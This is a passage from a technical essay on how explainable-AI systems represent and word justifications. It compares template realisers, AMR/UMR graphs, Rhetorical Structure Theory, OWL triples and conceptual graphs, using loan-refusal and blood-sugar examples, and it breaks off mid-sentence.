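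In the loan specification, only the verb "raise" indicates that missed payments caused the higher risk, and the software treats "raise" as just a word with a past tense. "The retired neighbours painted the wooden fence in two days" has the same structure: an adjective and a plural noun, a past-tense verb, an adjective and a singular noun, and a fixed string at the end. A program that searched stored explanations for causes could not tell the two apart unless someone also gave it a dictionary of causal verbs.

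The specification loses contrast in the same way. To connect the two loan sentences, a developer would add "however" to the second one: "However, the income lowered the estimated risk by 10 percentage points." "However" is correct because one SHAP value is positive and the other negative, but the specification no longer contains those signs. If someone replaced "however" with "therefore", SimpleNLG would produce an equally grammatical sentence, but the explanation would make no sense.

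The text also doesn't link the figure 25 to the SHAP value it came from or to the applicant's payment record, so an auditor would need a separate log to check it.

SimpleNLG was designed to handle grammar, so none of this is a fault in it. In the traditional sequence of tasks, relations such as contrast belong in the text plan, and a developer who builds one can store "contrast" there and derive "however" from it. But SimpleNLG doesn't require a text plan, and its project page describes its planning abilities as "just simple aggregation". A developer can go straight from a list of numbers to subjects and verbs, which leaves the grammatical specification as the only structured record of what the explanation contains. Baaj, Poli and Ouerdane criticised this practice in 2019.

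### A credit refusal in words

Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) built a complete system of this kind in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*. They trained a neural network on the German credit data and picked an applicant whom the network refused but the data listed as a good risk. They reasoned that people are most likely to want an explanation for a refusal they think is wrong. They used LIME to compute a weight for each of nine features, templates to plan the text, and SimpleNLG to produce the sentences.

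| Feature and value | LIME weight | Description in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Current account: in debit | −0.409 | Greatest contribution, 40% |
| Assets: none known | −0.164 | Important |
| Savings account: less than 100 | −0.152 | Important |
| Housing: free | +0.089 | Minor |
| Duration: 24 | −0.077 | Minor |
| Credit history: delayed payments | +0.061 | Minor |
| Other credit: none | +0.040 | Minor |
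| Credit value: 4870 | −0.034 | Minor |
| Purpose: new car | +0.008 | Minor |

Negative weights count towards refusal. After a short introduction, the text reads, "The decision reached by the algorithm is to refuse credit." It then gives the total influence as 81% for refusal and 19% for approval, lists the current account as the largest factor, and covers the remaining features in groups.

The percentages can be reconstructed by dividing each weight by the total, ignoring the signs. The nine weights add up to 1.033, and the current account's weight, 0.409, is 40% of that. According to the text, the current account "produced 40% of the whole decision". The arithmetic doesn't support such a strong claim, because LIME's weights need not add up to the network's output. The people who wrote the template chose that phrase, and the system would repeat it, with a different percentage, for every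 applicant.

Two smaller changes are easy to miss. The table lists the applicant's assets as "none known", but the text gives them as "none". The text describes the free housing and the new car as minor influences, although the housing has nearly twelve times the weight of the car.

The templates did correctly report that delayed payments counted slightly in this applicant's favour, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. A template can't make the mistake that GPT-4o-mini made with such features in the German loan study, because the direction it reports depends only on the sign of the number.

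Forrest and colleagues thought their text mentioned too many features. They had included all nine so that readers of the text and readers of the table would get the same information, which made the comparison fair.

### Explaining trees and rules

Templates also work with models that have readable rules. *ExpliClas* (Alonso and Bugarín, 2019) is a web service that explains classifiers built with Weka, a machine-learning toolkit. It covers three kinds of decision tree and one method that learns fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. It uses text and graphics to give a global explanation of how well the classifier works and a local explanation of each result.

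In *The use of an Explainable Artificial Intelligence Tool for Decision-making Support*, Alonso and Casalino (2019) tried the service on records of 100 Open University students, 39 of whom had passed their course. The classifier learned ten fuzzy rules and was right 81% of the time. One local explanation begins "Evaluation is Pass because interaction with subpages is medium", and adds that the student already had a higher-education qualification.

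The rule behind this sentence requires a score above roughly 0.11 for visits to the course's subpages, though scores from about 0.09 partly satisfy it. It has no upper limit. "Medium" presumably describes this student's own score. A student who visited the subpages far more often would also have met the condition, but a teacher reading the explanation could easily conclude that a medium amount is best. The explanation names the right features but omits the rule's threshold and its certainty factor, 0.91.

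The global explanation includes the sentence "This classifier is quite confusing because correctly classified instances represent a 81%." Here "because" introduces evidence for a judgment about the classifier, whereas in the local explanation it introduces the conditions that led to a result. The templates use the same word for both, so readers have to work out which meaning applies.

An early version of ExpliClas for decision trees also reported near misses. If a feature value was within 5% of a cut-off in the tree, the text included the category on the other side. For example, a user could read that a beer classified as porter might also be a stout, because its colour was close to the cut-off. A plain list of the conditions that applied would not include these alternatives.

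Another beer classifier used templates to explain a model that people can't read directly. In *Explainable AI Beer Style Classifier*, Alonso, Ramos-Soto and colleagues trained a random forest to choose among eight styles, and a single decision tree on the same data. When the two models agreed, the program turned the relevant branch of the tree into text. When they disagreed, which happened for 1.5% of the beers, it told the user it could not explain the decision. This avoids inventing a reason when the models disagree, but even when they agree on the style, the forest may have relied on different features from the tree.

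### Control and its price

The main advantage of templates and realisers is control. Gatt and Krahmer point out that a developer who writes the templates controls the quality of every sentence and can rule out ungrammatical ones. The output is also repeatable if the program doesn't vary its wording at random. Two applicants with the same numbers get the same letter, and a regulator can reproduce it by running the program again. Developers can also test the software systematically, as Cascallar-Fuentes and colleagues did with 202 automated tests of the Galician version of SimpleNLG.

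A template also can't make up a new fact while the program is running. A word like "dramatically", which Claude Sonnet 4.6 added to its refusal letter, is in a template only if someone put it there, and a reviewer can find it before any applicant reads it. Templates don't prevent developers' mistakes, such as the "40% of the whole decision", or correct an attribution that was already wrong. But a mistake in a template is the same every time, so a single fix corrects it for everyone.

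Template output is usually criticized for its style. Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020), in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models*, consider it easier to control but find that it sometimes sounds unnatural and lacks variation. For example, "quite confusing" was meant to convey that the student classifier mixes up passes and fails, but most readers would take it to mean that the classifier is hard to understand. Forrest's text refers to "‘housing’ with the value ‘free’" where a bank clerk would say that the applicant lives rent-free. In a small survey about the beer classifier, people's average agreement that the explanation was clear and needed no rewriting was only 2.98 out of 5.

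Repetitive wording is acceptable in some texts. Gatt and Krahmer suggest that readers welcome variety more in football reports than in weather forecasts, and a refusal letter is probably closer to a forecast. Two applicants who compared their letters might wonder why one said "raised" and the other "pushed up". Clumsy wording is a more serious problem, but a developer can fix much of it by writing more specific templates, such as a separate phrase for each type of housing. This takes more work, and Cascallar-Fuentes and colleagues warn that templates become harder to maintain as they grow.

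## Why might these formats fail to represent a justification?

In their 2019 paper, Baaj and colleagues argued that a program can print a correct, even graceful sentence without storing any record of how one fact explains another. This fault is harder to spot than clumsy wording.

1. AI systems justify a decision by selecting clues from their reasoning, and the selection takes no account of how the finished text should fit together.
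2. A program then hands the clues to a surface realiser such as SimpleNLG, which records only the roles that concepts play in the text.
3. An explanation needs explicit relations between its parts, such as cause, time and goal.
4. The format therefore loses what makes the text an explanation, and is unsuitable for the justifications that modern systems provide.

The first two points describe what developers were doing in 2019. The paper cites four systems as evidence, including Forrest's credit explainer, ExpliClas, and Baaj and Poli's own program. The third point draws on Miller and on psychologists' research into how readers understand stories. The six-page paper contains no experiment, so the argument depends on whether the formats lack these relations.

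Baaj and colleagues also examined three richer formats and found a different fault in each. Two sentences about a refused loan are enough to test all four:

- The long loan and the low balance together caused the refusal.
- The applicant lost a job before missing the payments.

The first has the form "A and B together cause C" and restates a lender's rule that requires both conditions. The second has the form "A happened before B". A lender might care about the order because losing a job can explain payments missed afterward but not payments missed before.

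### Subject, verb and object

A clause specification for the first sentence would look like this:

```
subject:   "the long loan" and "the low balance"
verb:      "cause"     tense: past
object:    "the refusal"
modifier:  fixed string "together"
```

Only the word "together" shows that neither condition was enough alone. Without it, the sentence could also describe a lender that refuses anyone who meets either condition. For the second sentence, a developer would specify two clauses and join them with "before". The software would treat "before" as just another word, as it did "however", so the objection applies to this format.

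### Graphs of a sentence's meaning

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) records the meaning of a sentence as a graph, in which the nodes are concepts and labelled links show how they relate. *Designing a Uniform Meaning Representation for Natural Language Processing* (Van Gysel, Vigus and colleagues, 2021) gives the graph for "The president pardoned him for health reasons". The main node, *pardon*, links to the president and to the person pardoned. Another node, *cause*, connects the pardon to the health reasons, although the sentence doesn't contain the word "cause".

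Baaj and colleagues objected that AMR belongs to the analysis of single sentences. It can label part of a sentence as a place or a time, they wrote, but it has no way to describe one event as occurring before another. Within a sentence, that is wrong. Slightly simplified, the AMR graphs for the two test sentences are:

```
(c / cause
   :ARG0 (a / and
            :op1 (l / loan :mod (l2 / long))
            :op2 (b / balance :mod (l3 / low)))
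   :ARG1 (r / refuse))

(l / lose
   :ARG0 (a / applicant)
   :ARG1 (j / job)
   :time (b / before
            :op1 (m / miss
                    :ARG0 a
                    :ARG1 (p / payment))))
```

ARG0 is whatever causes or loses something, and ARG1 is what is caused or lost. In the second graph, the missed payments are a separate event that comes after the job loss. The first graph conveys less than it appears to, because *and* groups the two causes without specifying whether both were necessary.

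AMR loses the order of events when only verb tense conveys it. Donatelli, Regan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Annotation of Tense and Aspect Semantics for Sentential AMR* that AMR annotations ignore tense. "When the payments stopped, the applicant had lost a job" therefore gets the same graph as "When the payments stopped, the applicant lost a job", though only the first clearly puts the job loss earlier. AMR also represents each sentence as a separate graph, so a two-sentence explanation becomes two unconnected graphs.

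Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR), which Van Gysel and colleagues designed as a successor to AMR, connects the graphs of separate sentences. An earlier extension of AMR could record that "he" in one sentence is a person named in another. UMR adds relations of time and certainty that can cross sentence boundaries. *Building a Broad Infrastructure for Uniform Meaning Representations* (Bonn, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news story that first reports that Edmund Pope tasted freedom. The second sentence mentions his conviction and sentencing, and the UMR graph places both before the event in the first sentence.

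These cross-sentence relations do not include cause. If a letter reports the missed payments in one sentence and the refusal in the next, the relations can show which came first but not that one led to the other. Baaj and colleagues' objection about time was fair in 2019, but UMR has since fixed that problem. The objection still applies to cause in any explanation longer than a sentence.

According to *Word Alignment-Based Evaluation of Uniform Meaning Representations* (2026), UMR files also record which words correspond to which concepts, which AMR omits by design. An auditor could use this record to trace "low balance" in a letter to a node in the graph, but not to trace that node to a number in the lender's model.

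Baaj and colleagues also thought it would be hard to adapt any of the three richer formats to a new purpose. AMR is meant mostly for analysing existing sentences, whereas an explanation system must produce sentences from facts. This seems a minor obstacle, since the abstract of *Abstract meaning representation (amr) 1.0 specification* lists text generation among AMR's formal origins, and *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) generates text from graphs. It is harder to build the graph from a model's output, which the developer has to do.

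### Relations between parts of a text

Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which Mann and Thompson set out in the 1980s, describes how the parts of a text work together. An analyst splits the text into small units and names the relations between them. Most relations join a nucleus, the unit that matters more to the writer, to a satellite that supports it.

RST can represent both test sentences. The lost job and the missed payments form a Sequence. The two loan conditions form a Conjunction, which becomes the satellite of a Cause relation with the refusal as its nucleus. In the RST site's *Relation Definitions*, Conjunction requires only that the joined items play comparable roles, so the analysis again doesn't show that both conditions were needed. RST also has one relation for the causes of deliberate actions and another for the causes of everything else, and a refusal by software doesn't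 clearly fit either.

RST separates the meanings of "because" better than the other formats do. ExpliClas used the word for both the conditions behind a result and the grounds of a judgement. In RST, a Cause satellite presents what brought a situation about, and an Evidence satellite presents something that makes the reader more willing to believe the nucleus. For example, an overdrawn account is evidence that someone is short of money, but the shortage caused the overdraft.

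The relation called Justify can mislead designers of explanation systems, because it has little to do with justifying a decision. It is meant to make the reader more willing to accept the writer's right to say something. In the RST site's example, the satellite is "Let's be clear", and the site acknowledges that the relation's name may seem inappropriate. *authority to speak*, a 2001 post on an RST mailing list, ties Justify to the writer's standing, such as that of a master who makes wagon wheels from oak. Evidence, by contrast, relies on facts that would count no matter who stated them. A bank uses Justify when it opens with "As your lender, we have to tell you", and Evidence or Cause when it goes on to cite the missed payments.

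Baaj and colleagues objected that RST is too coarse because it links stretches of text and can't represent concepts or the relations between them, such as one thing being a kind of another or a part of it. RST's definitions mostly support this objection. One relation, Elaboration, does cover whole and part, set and member, and general and specific, but RST doesn't treat these as separate relations, because analysts can't tell them apart in many texts. RST also doesn't analyse the inside of each unit. If a letter states in a single clause that a missed card payment counts as a default, RST treats the clause as one block of text and doesn't represent the concept of a default.

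A more serious problem for explanations is that RST assumes one main relation between neighbouring units, although two often hold at once. Moore and Pollack pointed this out in *A Problem for RST* (1992), using the example "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." The first sentence gives a cause of the expected veto and is also evidence that it will happen, but an RST analyst has to choose one relation.

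The choice of format affects what a system can say next. Moore and Pollack describe a speaker who asks a partner to come home by five so they can reach the hardware store before it closes. The partner replies that they don't need to go. If the speaker only wanted to make the trip possible, the sensible answer is "See you at the usual time." If the store was a pretext for a surprise party, the speaker needs a new reason for five o'clock. If a system records only that being home by five is a condition for reaching the store, it can't determine which reply is appropriate.

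A refused applicant might write back that the overdraft is now paid off. The decision may need to change if the lender's system cited the overdraft as a cause of the refusal, but may not if the system cited it only as a sign of wider money trouble. Moore and Pollack concluded that a system has to keep separate structures for how the facts are related and for what the writer is trying to achieve. They showed that combining the two into double labels fails because the structures have different shapes in some texts.

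### Triples

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. Developers often write ontologies in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, and store the facts as triples of subject, property and object, such as *(loan 17, has duration, 48 months)*. Baaj and colleagues thought that ontologies had the right level of abstraction, but objected that triples are unsuitable for causality and other logical operations, such as "A and B cause C".

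A triple can link only two things, so it can express "A happened before B", as in *job loss – before – missed payments*. "A and B together cause C" involves three things. Splitting it into *long loan – causes – refusal* and *low balance – causes – refusal* would leave out that the long loan and low balance jointly cause the refusal.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes these standards, had described a way round this 13 years earlier. W3C's *Defining N-ary Relations on the Semantic Web* (2006) gives patterns for relations among more than two things, including relations that need a certainty or a strength. The basic method is to create an extra item that stands for the relation itself:

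```
causation 1   has cause    long loan
causation 1   has cause    low balance
causation 1   has effect   refusal
```

OWL can also state, in logical form, the lender's rule that any long-loan application that is also a low-balance application is a refused application. Software can then infer the refusal. The objection is therefore mistaken about what the format can express.

OWL's semantics include no built-in notion of cause. OWL would use the same form of rule for a causal claim as for the statement that anyone who is both female and a parent is a mother, which involves no causation. The property *has cause* has no special effect unless a developer defines rules or writes code for it. Even then, the three triples don't show that both causes were needed.

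*RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Syntax* (W3C, 2024) describes a newer version of RDF, the standard that defines triples, in which one triple can be the object of another. A system could then record that a letter mentions an 18-month loan without asserting that the loan exists, which would suit counterfactual explanations. But the outer triple still has only three places, so "A and B cause C" still needs the extra item. The specification, since renamed *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), was a candidate recommendation in April 2026 and not yet a finished standard.

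A format can be a poor choice for representing something even if it is able to express it. Light and Schubert (1994), in *Knowledge Representation for Lexical Semantics*, made this complaint about first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". It could express all their examples, but only through unnatural paraphrases that developers found harder to understand and change. Baaj and colleagues would have had a stronger argument if they had made the same complaint about triples.

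### Does the criticism blame the wrong component?

Someone who builds text generators would probably reject the second step of the argument, saying that relations such as cause belong in the text plan and that a realiser only has to handle the grammar. Moore and Pollack mention that many systems were already using RST relations to structure their texts in 1992. On this view, the explanation systems of 2019 had skipped this planning step, and their developers only needed to restore it.

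This reply is right about text generation in general. Baaj and colleagues nearly concede this, because they criticise using a realiser *directly*, but their observation about practice still holds.

The reply also doesn't supply a common format. Developers tend to design messages for one application, and a program that expects a different format can't use a message such as *raises(missed payments, estimate, 0.25)*. Baaj and colleagues wanted a single format for every kind of model, which would also make it easier to produce explanations in several languages. Their best argument is for having a shared format, but an agreed format for text plans would serve just as well, so the argument gives little reason to prefer a format based on concepts.

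The first step, selecting clues, also limits the explanation, because a planner can only arrange what it receives. The planner can't report that two conditions were jointly necessary unless an earlier step has found that out, and SHAP values may not contain that information.

### Different models, identical numbers

Suppose two lenders each use a model whose output depends on only two conditions, a long loan (A) and a low balance (B). The output is the estimated risk of default, where 1 is certainty. The first model gives 1 only if both conditions hold. The second adds 0.5 for each condition that holds.

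| Conditions present | First model: 1 only if A and B | Second model: 0.5A + 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

An applicant meets both conditions, A and B, and the baseline is an application that meets neither. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average what a feature adds over every order in which the features can be added. In the first model, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it follows B, so its average is 0.5. In the second model, A adds 0.5 in either order. B gets 0.5 in both models for the same reasons.

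A template would therefore write the same sentence for both lenders: "The long loan and the low balance each raised your estimated risk by 50 percentage points." If the applicant then asks for a shorter loan, the first lender's estimate drops to 0% and the second's to 50%. With the 25% threshold from the German loan study, the first lender would approve the new application and the second would refuse it again.

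These two models are not a special case. Call the model's output *k* when only one of the conditions is present, whichever it is. Then A adds *k* if it comes first and 1 − *k* if it comes second, and its Shapley value is

½ (*k* + (1 − *k*)) = ½

The *k* cancels out, so the applicant can't learn it from the value, even though they need to know it. The value would still be 0.5 if *k* were 1, that is, if either condition alone made default certain and a shorter loan didn't help at all.

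SHAP normally averages over other applicants instead of starting from a baseline of zero, which would give the two models different numbers. But it would still give only one number per feature, and some additive formula would always match those numbers. Lundberg and Lee's proof rules out other ways of dividing up one model's estimate, but a different model could still have the same division.

This loss happens during justification extraction, before the program uses any format, so storing 0.5 and 0.5 in AMR or OWL would not recover *k*. The program would have to extract more information, for instance by running the model again without A and then without B, much as one would to find a counterfactual. That takes only two extra runs here, but the 17 features of the German study form 136 pairs, as well as larger groups, so a program would have to choose which to test.

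Once the program has the answer, it needs a format that can record it. None of the four formats, used in the obvious way, distinguishes "both were needed" from "each added something". If a format had a different relation for each, the developer would at least have to find out which was true.

### Reiter's requirements

In *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (2019), Reiter, who helped write SimpleNLG, started from the finished text instead of the data structure. Reiter argued that a good explanation needs a purpose, an intended reader, a narrative and causal structure, and a clear account of uncertainty and data quality. Of these, only the narrative and causal structure overlaps much with what Baaj and colleagues asked for.

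Reiter's main example is a report that specialists wrote for an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. It explains why water or gas is unlikely to be nearby. Pressure readings suggest barriers in the rock, so there could be gas above the oil, but this is unlikely because the oil could still absorb more gas at its current pressure. The report describes the water that came up in a test as "minor amounts". That is vague, but the engineers know what it means. A little water wouldn't affect the decision to drill, so the explanation isn't wrong if there is some water nearby.

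Explanations with different purposes need different texts and different tests of whether they work. The purposes Reiter lists include helping developers debug a system, helping users catch its mistakes, and building trust in its recommendations. The right explanation also depends on the reader. Reiter showed a professor of ecology explanations from a program that classified leaves. The professor struggled with some of them because the program relied on features that ecologist didn't normally use to tell leaves apart, so a better format for the same features would not have helped.

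Problems with data quality also go unrepresented mostly because programs don't extract them. In one of Reiter's examples, a model that predicts lung cancer was trained only on data from Americans but is used for a resident of Delhi who has been malnourished for most of her life. In another, a person who was adopted doesn't know whether lung cancer runs in the family, and the model produces an answer anyway. Both people should hear that the estimate may be less reliable for them. Triples can hold a degree of certainty, and UMR has six grades, from a firm yes to a firm no. But a program that extracts only SHAP values has no warning to store. The same would be true for a lender today using a model trained on the German applications from the 1970s.

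Reiter's discussion of narrative raises a difficulty for the third step of the 2019 argument. A statistical model gives John, a 67-year-old smoker, a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. According to Reiter, the most accurate explanation lists John's race, sex, age, schooling, family history and 50 years of smoking a pack a day, then gives the result. People would probably understand a story better. In Reiter's version, John has smoked for 50 years, *so* he may develop lung cancer, *even though* it doesn't run in the family.

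Reiter admits that this explanation is not the most accurate description of how the model works, since the model combines all the data and doesn't sort items into good and bad. The writer added "so" and "even though" to help the reader. A format that records cause and contrast would store these two relations in the same way as relations the model does contain, and an auditor looking at the graph couldn't tell them apart. Reiter leaves open the challenge of presenting a numerical model's reasoning as a narrative. One partial safeguard is to test each connecting word against the model. To justify "so", the estimate would have to fall when the program removes the smoking, and to justify "even though", it would have to rise when the program adds a family history of the disease.

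## What would a format designed for explanations contain?

Connecting words such as "so" and "even though" would be easier to test against a model if the format defined what each one stood for. Baaj and colleagues thought research on reading already offered something close to this. They recommended conceptual graph structures, which Graesser and others had used to represent what people understand from a text.

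### Nodes for facts, events and wishes

A story contains facts, happenings and wishes, and a conceptual graph structure has a separate type of node for each. There are five types in all (the loan examples are invented):

| Node | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | A noun | "Loan" |
| State | A fact that stays the same during the period covered | The account balance is low |
| Event | Something that happens | The applicant loses a job |
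| Goal | Something that someone wants to achieve | The applicant wants to buy a car |
| Style | The manner or intensity of something | "Suddenly" |

The nodes are connected by arrows, each labelled with one of the catalogue's 22 relations, such as "causes", "enables" or "implies". Each relation has a definition and a rule about which kinds of node it can connect. For example, the state "the cat is hungry" *initiates* the goal "the cat wants to eat". An "initiates" arrow must start from a state, an event or a style and end at a goal, so software could reject a graph in which hunger initiates another state. Entries can also list synonyms, inverses and a negation. "Initiates" has the synonym "elicits" and the negation "disables".

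Both test sentences about the refused loan fit this format. In one, a developer can join the long loan and the low balance with "and", then draw one "causes" arrow from the pair to the refusal. In the other, the developer can represent the job loss and the missed payments as two events, with time indexes that show which came first.

Baaj and colleagues admitted that the catalogue handles time and space less fully than some existing explainable systems do, and that it has no relation for disjunction, the ordinary "or". It does have "xor", which means one or the other but not both. A lender that refuses anyone with a long loan, a low balance or both would need "or" to express its rule.

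Goals raise another difficulty, which the paper doesn't discuss. Unlike a cat that wants to eat, a random forest has no goals, so the goals in an explanation of a credit decision would have to be the lender's, such as avoiding losses. No program can extract those from the model. Someone would have to add them, as Swartout did with the medical principles behind the digitalis program.

### Three rules and a cup of coffee

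The 2019 paper proposed this format without building a system that used it. Baaj, Poli and Ouerdane, now working with Maudet, presented a worked-out method in *Representation of Explanations of Possibilistic Inference Decisions* (2021). Their example is a small program that predicts the blood sugar of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Baaj goes through the calculation in a December 2021 talk, *Possibilistic rule-based system*.

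The program uses possibility theory, a way of reasoning with incomplete information. It gives every statement two degrees between 0 and 1:

- **Possibility** is the degree to which nothing known rules the statement out. A possibility of 1 is weaker than it sounds, because "it will rain" and "it won't rain" can both have it.
- **Necessity**, or certainty, is 1 minus the possibility that the statement is false.

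If π(*v*) is the possibility of a single value *v*, such as a medium blood sugar level, then for a set of values *P*:

Π(*P*) = the largest π(*v*) for any *v* in *P*

N(*P*) = 1 − Π(not *P*)

In the example, the patient wants to drink a coffee. That activity has possibility 1 and all others have 0. The patient's current level is medium with possibility 1, low with possibility 0.3, and high with possibility 0. The certainty that the level is medium is therefore 0.7.

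The program has three rules:

| Rule | If the activity is | and the current level is | then the future level is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dinner, lunch or drinking coffee | medium or high | high |
| 2 | sport, walking or a long sleep | low or medium | low |
| 3 | breakfast or drinking alcohol | low or medium | low or medium |

The program first works out how possible it is that each rule's premise (its "if" part) holds and how possible it is that it fails. Rule 1's premise holds with possibility 1. It could fail only if the current level is low, so it fails with possibility 0.3. The premises of rules 2 and 3 hold with possibility 0 and fail with possibility 1, because the patient is doing none of the activities they list.

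Each rule then sets a ceiling on how possible each future level can be. The ceiling depends on two parameters of the rule, *s* and *r*:

- For a level that the rule predicts, the ceiling is the larger of *s* and the possibility that the premise holds.
- For any other level, it is the larger of *r* and the possibility that the premise fails.

Here *r* is 0 for every rule, which means that a rule's conclusion is completely certain whenever its premise certainly holds. The value of *s* is 1 for rules 1 and 3, and 0.7 for rule 2. The program takes the lowest of the three ceilings as its result:

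| Future level | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | max(0, 0.3) = 0.3 | max(0.7, 0) = 0.7 | max(1, 0) = 1 | **0.3** |
| Medium | max(0, 0.3) = 0.3 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(1, 0) = 1 | **0.3** |
| High | max(1, 1) = 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 | **1** |

A high level is fully possible, and since the alternatives reach only 0.3, it is also certain to degree 0.7.

### From the rules to "because" and "even if"

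To explain one of these results, the method first selects the premises responsible for it. It keeps a premise if the possibility that the premise holds (or fails) equals the final result and is at least as large as the rule's parameter.

For the low level, only rule 1 qualifies. The answer to "Why not low?" is that rule 1's premise is certain to degree 0.7. If rule 1's *r* were above 0.3, the result would depend on the rules' parameters rather than on anything about the patient, so the method would give no justification in terms of premises, which is better than inventing one.

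All three rules qualify for the high level. Rule 1's premise is fully possible, and the premises of rules 2 and 3 are certain to degree 0.

The method then shortens the selected premises. Rule 1 mentions dinner, lunch and a high current level, none of which apply to this patient. The method keeps only the most possible values, drinking coffee and a medium level.

Rules 2 and 3 are treated differently because half of each premise is true. The patient's current level certainly is low or medium, but the activity does not match. The method uses a threshold, 0.1 in this example, to separate the two halves. The activities, whose certainty is below the threshold, go into the **justification**, the set of statements sufficient to justify the result. The current level goes into what Baaj calls the **unexpectedness**, a set of statements that seem to conflict with the result but play no part in determining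 it, and so can follow "even if".

This gives "even if" a basis that Reiter's "even though" lacked in the story about the smoker. Anyone with the rules can see that a low or medium level meets one of the two conditions for rule 2 to predict a low level.

Finally, the method stores the result as a nested conceptual graph, in which some nodes contain smaller graphs. In outline:

```
result          future level: high                         possible, 1

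isJustifiedBy   1. activity: drinking coffee               possible, 1
                   current level: medium                   possible, 1
                2. activity: sport, walking, long sleep    certain, 0
                3. activity: alcohol, breakfast            certain, 0

evenIf             current level: low or medium            certain, 1
```

The version with both links comes from Baaj's doctoral thesis, *Explainability of possibilistic and fuzzy rule-based systems* (2022), which also extends the method to fuzzy rules. Baaj's published code covers the blood-sugar example and a second example from the thesis.

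Baaj suggests an English text for the "isJustifiedBy" part that starts, "It is possible that the patient's blood sugar level will become high." Baaj then gives the patient's activity as drinking coffee and the current level as medium, and adds that it is "not certain" that the patient chose sport, walking, sleep, breakfast or alcohol. Baaj gives no English version of the "evenIf" part in the talk, but one might be "This could happen even if the current level is low or medium."

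That sentence would probably confuse a patient who had just read that the medium level was a reason for the prediction. Both statements follow from the rules, because a medium level satisfies part of each of the three premises.

The graph belongs to a more formal family of conceptual graphs and doesn't use Graesser's five node types or the catalogue of 22 relations. Its main links are "isJustifiedBy" and "evenIf", and "inferred" links connect the statements inside each justification. It has no link for cause, although the 2019 paper had criticised other formats for being unable to express one. Leaving it out is reasonable because the program applied a rule about coffee and has no model of what coffee does to the body.

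### What the blood-sugar graph loses

Sport and walking each have a possibility of 0 in the input, which rules them out completely. But the graph includes only their certainty, which is also 0, and the sentence describes them as "not certain". A patient who reads that might think they are still possible.

The loss occurs when the method selects the premises. The calculation for the high level uses only the possibility that rule 2's premise *fails*, which is 1. The possibility that it *holds*, which is 0, affects only the calculation for the low level, so the explanation of the high level leaves it out.

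A second patient shows how much this matters. Suppose this patient might drink coffee or might do some sport, and both have possibility 1. Everything else is the same. The program's results are now very different:

| Future level | Will drink coffee | Might drink coffee or do sport |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 1 |

For the second patient, every level is fully possible, so the program has predicted nothing. Yet the graph explaining the high level is the same for both patients. Drinking coffee is still the most possible activity in rule 1, the premises of rules 2 and 3 still have a certainty of 0, and the "even if" part is unchanged. The second patient would also read that the activity "is" drinking coffee, because the English text states what is "fully possible" as a fact.

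The graph would distinguish the two patients if it stored both degrees for every statement. A high level is certain to degree 0.7 for the first patient and 0 for the second. The program can already calculate these numbers, so storing them needs no new information from the model. The first patient's text could then say that a high level is likely to follow and that sport is not planned, though someone would have to decide what degree of certainty counts as "likely".

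The graph also has no place for a counterfactual. If the patient did some sport instead of drinking coffee, the three rules would give a low level a possibility of 1 and the other two levels a possibility of 0. Someone trying to avoid a high level would find that useful. The talk describes how to find which premises would push a result above or below a chosen value, but the graph records only the reasons for the actual result.

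The talk reports no test with patients or doctors. It illustrates the method with an example small enough to check by hand, so the example's flaws are easy to find.

### What does each type of explanation need?

The blood-sugar graph stores the content of a single explanation. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) aims to describe what explanations in general require. The ontology, written in OWL, connects an explanation to the recommendation it explains, the user's question, the knowledge behind the answer, and the AI method that produced it.

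It defines nine types of explanation and gives conditions for each. A trace-based explanation needs a record of the steps the system took. A case-based one needs a similar earlier case, and a contrastive one needs two recommendations and the facts that led to each. Before building a system, a developer can therefore find out which types of explanation it won't be able to give.

To find out which types of explanation doctors want, Chari and colleagues met three diabetes specialists, designed a prototype from what they learned, and watched clinicians use it on a complex case. More than half the time, the clinicians needed "everyday" explanations, which often drew on their own experience, or "contextual" ones about the patient's wider situation. A format that holds only facts from the model could not include either type.

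In one example, a doctor asks, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The ontology stores the fact that guidelines prefer Drug B, and the foil, which is that the patient has hyperglycemia (high blood sugar) and Drug A is not enough. Each is stored as a sentence in a text label, much like a fixed string inserted in SimpleNLG. Software can therefore identify "patient has hyperglycemia" as the foil, but the ontology does not represent what hyperglycemia is or why it makes Drug A insufficient. Chari and colleagues left the more detailed representation to future work, and the ontology does not generate text.

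They tested the ontology on five questions that a system designer might ask, such as which AI methods can produce trace-based explanations (knowledge-based systems and decision trees). The test checks that the ontology can supply the answers but doesn't measure whether explanations built this way are good.

*MetaExplainer* (2025) goes further by using language models to generate five types of explanation. In its user study, 20 university students and researchers who work with AI rated the explanations for satisfaction and the system for trust and curiosity. Like most ratings by readers, these measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

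### Adding facts from outside the model

Dragoni and Donadello, in *A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*, start from a neural network, which has no readable premises. In their example, someone photographs a meal with a health app and the network identifies the dish. The software then builds an "explanation graph" from three sources:

1. **The network's output.** Developers link each output by hand to features that people can understand, such as "contains bacon".
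2. **Public knowledge.** Existing ontologies add that cold cuts contain animal fats and salt, which can cause cardiovascular disease.
3. **Private knowledge.** The user's health record adds their age and the fact that they have high blood pressure.

A template system turns the graph into a message. The message tells the user that they have eaten five portions of cold cuts this week when the maximum is two, describes the risk to the heart, adds that people over 60 are particularly at risk, and ends by suggesting fresh fish. The graph can also record who may see each fact, so a doctor and a patient receive different versions.

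The links in the first step take the form of "comprehension axioms". For one output *O* and features *A*₁ to *A*ₗ, an axiom is:

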